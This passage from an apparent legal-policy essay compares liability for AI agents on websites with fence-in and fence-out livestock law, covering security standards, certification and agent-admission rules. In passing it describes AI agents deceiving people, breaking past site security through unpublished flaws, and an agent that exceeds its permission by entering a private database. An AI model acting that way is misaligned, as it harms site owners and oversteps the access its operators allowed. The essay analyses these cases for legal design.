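Neither fencing in nor fencing out describes deception by an AI agent, because a fraudulent message arrives through an inbox that its owner keeps open to receive mail. If strict liability covered every harmful statement, a company would have to pay for honest mistakes that a human speaker could make without penalty. Ramakrishnan's reformed negligence rule suits these cases better, since it would cover emotional as well as economic injury. The fence comparison should therefore be limited to agents that enter where they have no permission and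 the injuries that follow. Other law should govern fraud, defamation and manipulation.

### Agents that look for gaps

California's lawful-fence standard could stay nearly unchanged after 1919 without leaving farmers defenceless, but a computer security standard might be useless after two years.

An outdated standard would also change who pays. Once every site could easily meet it, a rule meant to make victims protect themselves would compensate nearly all of them, and careful developers would pay for break-ins that an ordinary update would have stopped. If officials overreacted and wrote a standard that only banks could meet, small sites would again bear their own losses, as under plain fence-out.

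Frequent revision is difficult. Haykel examines a California bill, SB 813, under which private bodies would certify AI developers, giving them a defence in some lawsuits. New AI abilities could make the protective measures obsolete within weeks or months, possibly before a certificate expired. The certifying bodies would also need developers' business, which could tempt them to be lenient, and the state's attorney general might lack the expertise to notice. Bodies that certified websites would face similar temptations.

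California's fence statute offers part of a solution. It describes a fence with three strands of barbed wire but also accepts any other fence of equal or greater "height, strength and capacity", so builders can use new materials without waiting for the legislature. A security standard could go further and specify upkeep instead of equipment. It might require a site to install urgent security updates within a set number of days, replace exposed passwords and keep records of who logged in. A court could check when the site did these things almost as easily as a fence viewer could measure the gap between two posts.

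Some agents would still get through by using flaws that nobody had published. In explaining the lawful-fence rule, Ellickson thinks it sensible to charge the rancher when cattle break through a sound fence, because the rancher can best discover which of his animals jump or push. This suggests that developers should pay when agents get through, because they are better placed than websites to test what a new model can get past. Agents' ability to learn thus strengthens the case for liability at the source, but a lawful-fence rule can still work if someone has the money and duty to keep the standard current.

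### Agents that websites want

Few farmers want stray cattle on their land, but many website owners want visits from some agents. An online shop may welcome an assistant that buys things for its user, tolerate a search engine's crawler up to a certain number of requests, and refuse a program that copies its catalogue. A plain fence-in rule that made every unannounced visit a trespass would require deployers to ask before each one, and much useful traffic would stop. This difference favours an open default for public pages, which is closer to a fence-out rule.

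Landowners also admitted some livestock by contract, as when a forest owner leased out grazing. Websites need a quicker way to state their terms. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a file listing the kinds of agent a site admits. A personal assistant might have a daily limit, and a program collecting training data might need a licence. The site's server would automatically apply the terms for each agent's declared purpose. It would apply the wrong terms to an agent that declared a false purpose, so this proposal too depends on reliable identification.

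Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require major platforms to admit approved agents, even those they had not invited. Warner's office (2026) says that the bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents, which would have to protect users' data and act in users' interests. Biometric Update reports that, under the June draft, a platform could still refuse an agent whose provider had not registered, had repeatedly helped fraud or had ignored a user's withdrawal of consent. A platform that must admit agents has less power to fence them out, which strengthens its claim to compensation if one of them does damage.

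The hardest cases involve agents that begin with permission and then exceed it. Ellickson notes an exception to strict liability for cattle that stray from a highway while their owner is driving them along it. The farmer beside the road must prove that the owner managed the herd negligently. Similarly, the retailer's agent was lawfully reading public prices when it entered the wholesaler's private database. If courts followed the highway exception, the wholesaler would have to prove negligence. But a deployer can choose which systems its agent can reach before the task begins, while a cattle owner has to use the existing road and rely on whatever fences the neighbours have built. This greater control is a good reason not to extend the exception to agents that leave public pages for private systems.
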